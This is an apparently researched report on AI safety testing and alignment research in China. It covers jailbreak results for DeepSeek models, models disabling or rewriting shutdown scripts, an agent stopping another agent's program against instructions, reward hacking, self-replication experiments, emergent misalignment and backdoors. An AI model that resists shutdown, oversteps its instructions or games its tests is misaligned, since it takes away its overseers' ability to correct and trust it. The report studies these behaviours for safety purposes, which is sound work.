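DeepSeek's models have had the most outside testing. In September 2025, CAISI used a common jailbreak on R1-0528, then the company's most secure model. The model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

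DeepSeek has since improved its testing. It paid Concordia AI to test the August 2026 version of V4 Pro against the April version, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to change or block the findings.

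V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a person find and exploit security flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It was much safer than the April version. With extra guardrails around the model, it did at least as well on safety as comparable open-weight models.

The protection was weak against determined attackers. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised its resistance by 18 to 47 points, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. The American group FAR.AI had already found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

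V4 Pro had limited ability to copy or improve itself, or to act covertly for long, but the shutdown tests are the most interesting for alignment. Without guardrails, the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40 per cent of relevant cases, compared with 12 per cent with guardrails.

In October, Fangcun AI, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, got a similar result with the smaller V4.1-Flash. It had no funding or special access from DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

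The fall from 39 to 2 per cent suggests that V4.1-Flash was trying to finish its task and had no strong aim to stay switched on. This is less worrying than a desire to survive, but a more capable system could do serious damage for the same reason. American models have the problem too. In 2025, Palisade Research in California found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in a similar experiment.

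Both Concordia and Fangcun warn that DeepSeek's models often seemed to detect that they were being tested. A model that does so may behave better than usual, or it may treat the shutdown script as part of a puzzle to solve. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often the models would resist shutdown in practice. Concordia's testers also saw V4 Pro look for answers directly or exploit flaws in the test environment, so DeepSeek has not eliminated reward hacking.

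### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares models from 15 developers around the world. It covers hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, a model gets two scores:

- The capability score comes from tests of dangerous skills, such as exploiting software flaws or correcting laboratory procedures.
- The safety score comes from tests of behaviour, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests, withstands jailbreaks and answers honestly.

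A risk index combines a model's capability with the strength of its safeguards. The index is high for a capable model with weak safeguards, so it can rise as a model becomes more capable even if its safeguards stay the same.

This happened often in the year before the first report, which came out in late 2025. The highest index of any model rose by 50 per cent for loss of control, 38 per cent for biology, 31 per cent for hacking and 17 per cent for chemistry. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* attributes much of the problem to reasoning models, which were far more capable than other models but only about as safe.

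On the platform, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had low risk indices in all four areas. Among the Chinese models, the indices for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax peaked early in hacking, biology and chemistry, then declined, while Tencent's rose steeply in biology. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 on a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak. But loss-of-control risk rose sharply for xAI's Grok, which is also American, so the results are better evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are careful than that American developers in general are.

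The measures of loss of control are indirect. One of the main ones is a test of honesty, on the theory that a dishonest model might hide its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80 on this test, and 30 per cent scored below 50.

By the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that frontier models in general were becoming better safeguarded against misuse but no safer against loss of control. One likely reason is that developers know how to train a model to refuse more requests and how to add filters, but neither method makes an agent more honest or more willing to be switched off.

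Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 and reported that risk indices had increased several times over and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may have used different tests as well as different models, so part of the increase could come from the change in method. But an upward trend is consistent with the large jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI measured that spring.

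### CAICT's tests

In July 2025 CAICT tested the safety of 15 models as programming assistants. Nine were from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. These results led Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI, to withdraw his earlier claim that CAICT's tests had narrowed to hallucinations.

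CAICT doesn't usually name the models behind its scores, so customers can't avoid the two high-risk models, and the developers of those models face no public pressure to improve them. Companies register for the tests voluntarily and receive certificates. The July round included no American models, so it doesn't show whether Chinese models were worse than American ones.

In February 2026, CAICT expanded its benchmark to cover deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. This was an important change for a state-backed tester, but results have been slow to arrive. The first results in 2026 were about AI agents on phones and other devices, and the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* points out.

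### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index compares companies' practices instead of their models. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The overall score is the average of six areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C. The table shows four of them.

| Company | Overall score | Current harms | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
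|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | 2.66 | B− | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta (US) | 1.32 | D− | D+ | C− | F |
| Zhipu (China) | 0.88 | C− | F | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | C− | F | D− | F |
| xAI (US) | 0.65 | F | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | D− | F | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

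Zhipu and Alibaba get grades close to those of OpenAI and Google on current harms, which include standard safety benchmarks, privacy and the labelling of AI-generated content, areas Chinese law also covers. They get failing grades on risk assessment, where no national rule applies. These grades fit Graylin's finding that Chinese labs treat safety as a compliance matter.

Low grades partly reflect a lack of disclosure, because the institute relies on public documents and a survey that neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would fail. No Chinese company's grade has risen since the previous edition, and those of Zhipu and DeepSeek fell. The evidence predates GLM-5.3's staged release and DeepSeek's outside test, so the next edition should show whether these steps improved the grades.

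No company, including the leaders, got better than a D+ for existential safety, which includes having a credible plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers also found almost no truly independent checks of companies' safety tests anywhere. DeepSeek's contract with Concordia allowed more independence than many American arrangements because DeepSeek could not edit the report.

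### Lower concern or a later start

Chinese developers may do less safety work because they care less about catastrophic risks, or they may be doing what any company would do if it were months behind and had less money. If they are simply behind, their safety practice should improve as their models do, but if they don't share the concern, more capable models and more money will not be enough to improve it.

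Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, offered a version of the second explanation in autumn 2026. According to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), he questioned whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up. A developer that trails American companies can also argue that its new model adds little danger, because people have already lived with equally capable American models for months. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because the American models stayed behind their developers' safeguards.

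GLM-5.3 supports this explanation, because Zhipu became more careful when its model became good at hacking. xAI and Mistral support it in part. Both have weak safety practices and neither is Chinese, so a Chinese company's low grade doesn't by itself show a Chinese attitude to safety. But xAI had plenty of money and computing power, which suggests that a company's priorities also matter.

The delay in Chinese safety frameworks is hard to explain by capability alone. OpenAI had outsiders test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources before releasing it in March 2023, and Anthropic published its first safety framework that September. Chinese models passed GPT-4 in 2024. If safety practice had followed capability with the usual delay of less than a year, Chinese companies would have published frameworks long ago.

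A lack of money doesn't explain it well either. Alibaba and ByteDance are rich, and Zhipu's market value in August 2026 was many times what Anthropic's was when Anthropic wrote its first framework. A few people can write a framework in a few months, and publishing the results of completed tests costs almost nothing. A lack of money better explains the shortage of expensive work, such as long trials with human experts or large alignment teams.

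Chinese companies are also aware of the debate about AI safety. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, one large technology company has an AI agent that reads American discussions of the subject and reports on them every day. Zhipu's leaders have spoken openly about existential risk, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found no concrete plans for addressing it. The index made the same criticism of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Chinese companies seem to have considered catastrophic risks but given them a low priority.

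Lower priority therefore explains most of the record up to mid-2026, while the changes since August look more like a response to greater capability, perhaps with some pressure from the government. Several kinds of evidence could separate the explanations better:

- **Spending after a windfall.** If money was the obstacle, Zhipu's Safety Center should grow at least as fast as the rest of the company after the July share sale.
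- **Practice at equal capability.** Researchers could compare what a Chinese developer does when its model reaches a given level with what American companies did at that level. This would remove the effect of being behind.
- **Cheap measures.** A company that still publishes no framework or test results in 2027 can't plausibly blame a lack of funds.
- **Risks without an immediate victim.** Hacking threatens Chinese banks and ministries today, so a company might limit it without caring about loss of control. A delay because a model deceived its testers or resisted shutdown would be much stronger evidence of concern about alignment, and no Chinese developer has announced one.

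## Alignment research done in China

Most of China's alignment research comes from universities and state-backed institutes rather than companies' small safety teams. The amount of research has grown quickly, but most of the best-known work concerns current models, and researchers often experiment on models hundreds of times smaller than those Chinese companies now release.

### Who publishes, and how much

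Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted an average of six papers a month on frontier AI safety between spring and autumn 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the next half-year. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports later Concordia counts of about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026.

Concordia reads the papers instead of searching for the word *anquan*, so its count leaves out most work on censorship or data security. In 2024 it counted papers, including preprints, that studied large models or AI for science and had substantial contributions from Chinese authors. The count is still much broader than alignment, because it includes work on watermarks, deepfake detection and defences against jailbreaks. It may also understate research on how models work internally, since much of that research uses models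 too small to qualify. The two recent figures each cover a single month, so the growth rate between them is uncertain.

Concordia's 2024 list included 11 research groups. To be listed, a group needed a member among the last two or three authors, who usually direct the work, on at least three qualifying papers. By 2026 Concordia listed 28 groups, 20 of them at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten, although safety is not its stated focus, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*.

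Much less is known about how this research is funded. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan (about $2 billion) to scientific research in 2023, but according to EconoTimes, nobody separates out the share for AI safety. Foreign charities must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner's bank account. Corvino argues that these conditions favour established institutions, while commercial safety firms depend on what customers will pay for. Customers will pay to prevent embarrassing chatbot output, but few have a reason to fund research on superintelligence.

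China also has a self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which dates from February 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its Chinese name puts development before safety and includes the term "research network". In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the Shanghai conference, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reported, and companies renewed their safety pledges under its name. Both are convening activities, whereas UK AISI employs its own staff to test models.

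### Safe RLHF

The best-known Chinese alignment method came from Peking University in October 2023. At the time, developers trained chatbots mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. The reward model's single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so annotators have to decide for themselves which matters more.

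Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two:

1. Annotators mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.
2. They compare answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, and gives harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.
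4. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model with the highest average reward whose average cost stays under a limit.

In symbols, the last step is

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

where E means the average over the model's answers and d sets how strict the limit is. Standard training can't handle a limit like this directly, so the researchers turned it into a penalty:

E[R] − λ(E[C] + d)

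The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily training penalizes harm. Training alternates between improving the model at the current λ and adjusting λ, which rises if the average harm score is over the limit and falls if it is under.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can respond to risky questions in two ways. A detailed answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, and a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With d at zero, training compares the two like this:

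| λ | Detailed answer (4 − 3λ) | Refusal (1 + λ) | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Detailed answers, so cost and λ rise |
| 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | Neither |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Refusals, so cost and λ fall |

The weight on cost stays near 0.75. If the model finds a third kind of answer that is both useful and harmless, with a reward of 3 and a cost of −1, that answer scores 3.75 at this weight, higher than either of the others. The method can therefore improve helpfulness and harmlessness together.

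The example also shows a weakness of limiting only the average cost. If the model can choose only between the first two responses, it can give the detailed answer a quarter of the time and still meet the limit, because the refusals' negative costs offset the harm. Setting d to 0.6 would reduce that share to a tenth. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to be harmless, but reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, so they limited the average instead.

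The researchers applied three rounds of the method to Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA. On a set of test questions, annotators judged 53 per cent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.5 per cent of the final model's. Human evaluators also rated the final model 364 points higher for helpfulness on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. Annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately (69 and 67 per cent of the time) than when they gave one overall preference (62 per cent). The researchers also tried seven fixed penalties from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable penalty.

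The test questions came partly from the team's own attacks on its models. The method covered only single questions and answers, not long conversations or agents. A version of the cost model trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86 per cent of test answers as safe or unsafe. A language model optimized heavily against such a cost model can learn to produce answers that the cost model misclassifies, which is another example of reward hacking.

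Later researchers have kept the basic idea and changed how training enforces the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of one that adjusts during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several other variants, including HC-RLHF, which requires the model to meet the limit with high statistical confidence, and SafeDPO, which removes the reinforcement learning step. The 2026 paper's method leaves the model's weights unchanged and weighs reward against harm while the model writes its answer.

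Treating safety as a constraint, rather than trading it off against usefulness, could also suit more capable systems. But all these versions need a person or a trained model to recognise harmful answers. They help a developer act on a judgement about harm, but they don't improve that judgement when the system understands its work better than its overseers do.

### Why alignment is easy to undo

Another group at Peking University, with some of the same members, asked why a small amount of further training can remove a model's safeguards. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that models are elastic, meaning that pretraining gives a model a pattern of behaviour, alignment training moves it away from that pattern, and later training lets it spring back. "Resist" is a metaphor from physics and doesn't imply that the model has goals and defends them.

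Their first experiment compared moving forward through alignment training with moving back. They trained three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on example answers, and saved a copy of each after every third of the data. Then they trained the first copy to imitate the second copy's answers (forward) and the second to imitate the first's (back), and did the same for the other pairs. Going back produced a lower training loss, meaning smaller prediction errors, in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on one dataset, the loss was 0.167 going from the third copy to the first and 0.235 going from the first to the third. In the closest comparison, the loss was 0.1719 going back and 0.1721 going forward.

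The 27 out of 27 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two directions use different texts as targets. An earlier copy's answers may be easier to predict, which would lower the loss for going back even without any pull toward pretraining.

The second experiment is closer to the practical worry. The researchers trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. The good and bad examples were safe and unsafe answers in one version, and positive and negative film reviews in the other. Models that had seen more good examples started out better, but they deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model returning close to its pretrained behaviour. Performance also declined faster in models with more pretraining and in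 larger models (the researchers tested versions of Qwen with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters).

The bad examples themselves teach bad behaviour, so the experiment can't cleanly distinguish a model reverting to its earlier behaviour from one learning something new. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that even harmless further training can weaken safeguards, and that finding fits their account better.

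They also offer a mathematical reason, based on the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives a text a probability of 1/8 can store it in 3 bits, since 2³ = 8, so better prediction means shorter files. Training a model on several datasets is like squeezing them all into a limited space. Saving a little space per page on a huge dataset saves more in total than saving a lot per page on a tiny one, so the best compressor prioritizes the huge dataset.

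Now add a little new data. The model has to make room for it, and compresses everything else slightly less well. The theorem states that

loss of compression on alignment data ≈ k × loss of compression on pretraining data

up to a constant factor, where k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. If k is 1,000 and the new training costs the model 0.0001 bits per token on pretraining text, it costs around 0.1 bits per token on alignment text. Pretraining datasets are vastly larger than alignment datasets, so alignment should be the first thing to go.

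The proof makes some strong assumptions. It treats the model as if it compressed all the datasets together, but developers train on them one after another and may never show the model its pretraining text again. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the paper calls the theory's main limitation. Testing elasticity over a model's whole training was also too expensive.

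If the result holds for much larger models, it matters for superintelligence as well as for chatbots. A developer that aligned a system and then kept training it, or let it keep learning after deployment, could unintentionally undo the alignment. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest Qwen model in the experiment. Developers also now do far more reinforcement learning after pretraining. That training might belong with pretraining on the large side of the theory's ratio, in which case a model could revert to habits it learned during reinforcement learning, such as gaming its graders.

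### Yellow and red lines in Shanghai

The Shanghai AI Laboratory turned Zhou Bowen's AI-45° Law, the rule that safety and capability should advance together, into a research programme. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) divides the work into three layers. The first aligns models approximately, the second gives people ways to intervene, and the third has the system reflect on its own behaviour. The safeguards include both parts of the system and external checks.

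The third layer is the most relevant to superintelligence and the hardest to trust. A system that could reflect honestly on its own flaws would help greatly, but people would need to verify its honesty, and they could do that only through the outside checks.

In 2025, the laboratory and Concordia made the law more concrete with a framework that sets two thresholds for each danger. Crossing the yellow line is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards and a more controlled release. The red line marks an unacceptable risk, at which development or release should stop. To decide whether a model has crossed either line, testers consider where it runs, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. The same model can therefore pose different risks in a chat window and on a server with access to its own weights.

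Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this framework to about 20 Chinese and Western models in seven risk areas. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed even the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. For self-replication and strategic deception, most models stayed below the yellow line, but some reasoning models crossed it. Most models crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks.

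Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI that the concerns and findings resembled those of Western researchers. This similarity may make it easier for China and the United States to agree on what to test for. It is less useful as independent confirmation of the findings, because Chinese testers often adapt methods and benchmarks from abroad.

The hacking result was out of date a year later, when the best American models completed most of UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab published an update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which has harder hacking scenarios and covers five areas, including deception and self-replication. It also examines whether models can persuade other models, and tests countermeasures.

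The most original part of the update covers what the researchers call "mis-evolution". Many agents now keep notes between tasks and write small programs to reuse. An agent that once finished a job by skipping a safety check might save the shortcut and repeat it for months. Its weights would not have changed, so a developer who tested the model only before release would miss the problem. More capable agents will probably accumulate more of this material, and their overseers will find it harder to read.

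Developers don't have to follow the laboratory's lines, but the approach is spreading. In November 2026, three employees of Zhipu and five people from Concordia wrote a safety framework for open-weight models, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Zhipu had not published a safety framework as of June.

### Can a model copy itself?

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had already announced that models had crossed one of these red lines, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if the model produced a separate, running copy of itself without human help.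 Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

With only ten trials, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 81 per cent for Llama and from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent for Qwen. The experiment establishes that both models could do the task at least some of the time, but not that Qwen was better at it.

The significance of that result depends on how much of an escape the test included. The models had access to their own weights and permission to use the machine. They did not have to steal the weights from a guarded server, pay for computing power elsewhere or hide from anyone looking for them. Without those obstacles, self-replication mostly involves copying files and starting a program, which system administrators do every day. Both models were also open-weight, so people had already made many copies of them.

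Pan and colleagues drew much larger conclusions, writing that models could use replication to avoid shutdown and create chains of copies, and that humanity could eventually face an uncontrolled population of AIs. The experiment supports the first step in this scenario, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would try to copy itself without being asked, or whether the copies would survive for long on the open internet.

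The group's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), tested 32 systems, and 11 of them replicated themselves. Some used models with as few as 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer. The researchers also explained why companies such as OpenAI and Google had found little risk. Earlier evaluators had tested separate skills that replication might need and concluded that models lacked the planning and persistence for some of them, while the Fudan group tested the whole task.

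Testing the whole task is better in principle, because a model may find a way around a skill it lacks. But this task was also easier than the escapes other evaluators had in mind. Different definitions probably also explain the later results. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory placed most models in its green zone for self-replication, half a year after Fudan had declared the red line crossed. In 2026 Concordia found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro had only limited ability to copy itself, although it is far more capable than Qwen 2.5. A government that wanted to ban self-replicating AI would first have to decide which of these tests to use.

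Chinese researchers have continued to study self-replication by AI agents. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* mentions a later paper that tries to quantify the risk. Experiments are more useful for alignment when researchers give an agent an ordinary task and observe whether it copies itself without being told to.

### Systems smarter than people

Alignment methods for superintelligence, unlike those for today's products, have to work even when people can't judge the system's output and when the system can detect that it is being tested. Safe RLHF doesn't meet the first requirement, and most risk evaluations don't meet the second. The work on elasticity does better because it concerns how training changes a model and doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

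Scalable oversight addresses the first question directly. It covers ways for people to supervise work they couldn't check unaided, such as having one AI look for mistakes in another's output. In 2024 Concordia AI found only preliminary attempts at this in China, among them papers by Yang Yaodong of Peking University, a senior author of both the studies described above. In these papers, a weaker model learns to correct a stronger one. This would be valuable if it kept working as the gap in ability grew, but the weaker model can't correct errors it doesn't notice.

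Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, bears on the second question. A model may give testers the answers they want, but its internal workings may be harder to disguise. Concordia found little such research on large models in 2024. One exception came from another Peking University laboratory, whose researchers could tell from a model's internal activity which beliefs it attributed to different people. Similar methods might one day show that a model is telling its overseers something it does not believe.

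The field has since moved closer to these problems. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* includes a 2026 selection of Chinese papers on interpretability, agents that put finishing a task above safety, and agents that disguise misaligned actions. Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing works with a laboratory named after "superalignment", the alignment of systems more capable than people. In February, the institute released its own set of frontier risk tests (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, *ForesightSafety Bench*, 2026). Such tests can reveal problems, but researchers still have to work out how to remove them through training.

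Perhaps a minority of the 57 papers a month would help much with superintelligence, though Concordia's categories don't allow a more exact estimate. The same is probably true of Western research, which also includes many papers about jailbreaks, refusals and biased answers. RLHF began as alignment research before it became the standard way to make chatbots pleasant to use.

Chinese and Western alignment research still differ on problems that don't yet affect any customer, which Western companies and non-profits have paid people to study for years. In a well-known example that Ji and colleagues cite, Anthropic trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared, then showed that ordinary safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Researchers inside a frontier company can also run such experiments on its newest models before release. Most Chinese alignment groups are at universities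 and have to work with public weights and whatever chips they can get.

This handicap is smaller than it would be in most fields, because Chinese companies publish capable models. A university group can examine the internals of a model with more than two trillion parameters if it has the hardware to run it, but it can't change how the company trains the next one. Both Peking University studies used small models, and a company with a frontier model would have to use its own computing power to find out whether the results hold at full size.

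## Chinese open-weight models as material for alignment research

Alignment researchers outside China also depend on Chinese companies' models. Alibaba's Qwen models and DeepSeek's models let them run experiments that few outsiders can run on the best systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Researchers have learned a lot from these experiments, but some of the results hold for Qwen and few other models.

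### What access to the weights allows

A user of a closed model sends it text and gets text back. OpenAI also lets customers train some of its models further on their own examples, but it keeps the resulting weights.

A researcher who downloads a model can record its activations (the numbers its internal units produce as it processes a text) and overwrite some of them to see how the answer changes. They can also train a flaw into the model to check whether a proposed test detects it. Other teams can repeat the work on the same weights, which is often impossible with closed models because companies change and retire them.

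*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, the largest such family on the site. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of the site's downloads that August. Both figures cover every kind of use, so they are only indirect evidence of how much safety research relies on these models. Most of this research uses small models that Alibaba still publishes, so the company's decision to keep its newest flagship closed has not yet affected it.

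### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes without mentioning them. They then asked it about subjects unrelated to programming. It sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the end of humanity. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the trained model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had picked because they showed interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

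Other teams have since produced the effect by rewarding models for gaming their graders, which supports the worry that badly designed training environments lead models to misbehave in other settings.

GPT-4o's weights are closed, so outsiders could not examine them to find the cause. Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in smaller open models, including Qwen, by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. According to *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they needed only a rank-1 adapter, the smallest kind of add-on, and did not retrain the original weights. A rank-1 adapter multiplies one column of numbers by one row and adds the result to a grid of weights. A 5,000 by 5,000 grid holds 25 million weights, but its adapter has only 10,000 numbers.

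Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used Turner's data to find out which parts of a model produce the bad answers:

1. They trained three copies of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, one on each kind of bad advice.
2. They compared each copy's activations on 50 pairs of good and bad answers. The average difference gave them a direction associated with misalignment.
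3. They tested 368 attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another. They transplanted each head's output from the misaligned copy into the original model and measured how far this pushed the original in the bad direction.
4. They took the five heads with the largest effect and did the reverse, replacing their output in the misaligned copy with the original model's.

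| Bad advice in training | Misaligned answers | With the five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the heads were among the top five in all three copies. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, but the difference from random heads was large for financial and sports advice. Only the first of these steps would be possible through a paid interface.

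In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the idea that models have a general switch for bad behaviour. When they took the direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from another copy trained on bad medical advice, the second copy behaved worse. They could also predict which test questions a model would tend to answer worse after harmful training, by measuring beforehand how close each question was to the training examples in the original model's activations. Closer questions tended to get worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and bad behaviour across 12 settings, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, while keeping the content the same cut the rate of misaligned answers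 by 52.5 per cent on average.

Superficial features of the training data can also make a fix for misalignment look more effective than it is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned by training it on bad financial advice, then trained it on good advice. Just 40 good examples seemed to fix the model, and it then resisted a second round of training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

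Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became broadly misaligned both times, and three others did so once. Because they could save a copy of each model every few steps, they saw that the misalignment appeared late. After 8 of 40 steps, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93 per cent of the coding task and showed no significant misalignment. A developer could therefore often avoid the misalignment by stopping training early. OpenAI's customers don't get intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they can't choose the stopping point this way.

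*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that training on insecure code made GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models less aligned. Large Chinese models are reasonable stand-ins for closed American ones, at least on this question.

### Getting a model to say what it knows

If a capable AI system hid information from its overseers, they would want a way to extract it. To test an extraction method, researchers need a model that hides information they already know. They usually train a model to keep a secret, but an artificial secret may be unusually easy to find. Chinese models provide real cases of concealment, because their developers train them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts.

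Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, turned this into a test:

1. They generated 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive subjects, among them Falun Gong, China's policies towards Uyghurs and the 1989 protests in Beijing.
2. They had Qwen3-32B answer each question five times and kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, ten for tuning their techniques and 90 for the test.
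3. They extracted more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored OpenAI model and had a Google model check them.
4. They counted how many of these facts two Qwen models stated or contradicted, with and without each technique.

One successful technique dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "unbiased AI" corrects a censored one. Another placed 16 truthfully answered questions on other subjects before the sensitive one. The researchers also trained the models on examples of honesty unrelated to China, which raised the share of facts the smaller Qwen model stated across ten answers from 26 to 73 per cent. The model must have known the facts already, because the examples did not mention the censored topics.

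The two techniques that needed no training also worked on DeepSeek's R1, MiniMax's M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. These much larger models had all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty without the techniques. No technique eliminated all false answers.

Catching the false answers was easier than preventing them. The researchers showed the censored model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. It judged their accuracy nearly as well as the uncensored OpenAI model did.

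The censorship seems shallow, which makes this result less encouraging for the oversight of more capable systems. Training on ordinary chat data, with no emphasis on honesty, also made the Qwen models more truthful, so the successful techniques may work mostly by disrupting a habit. A system that concealed something to achieve an aim would have a reason to keep concealing it in any format. The Qwen models may not be concealing anything in that sense. Their pretraining text probably contains both official and foreign accounts, and they may simply produce whichever fits the setting. There is some evidence that they distinguish the two. A simple classifier, trained on activations from unrelated true statements made under honest and dishonest instructions, could often pick out their censored answers.

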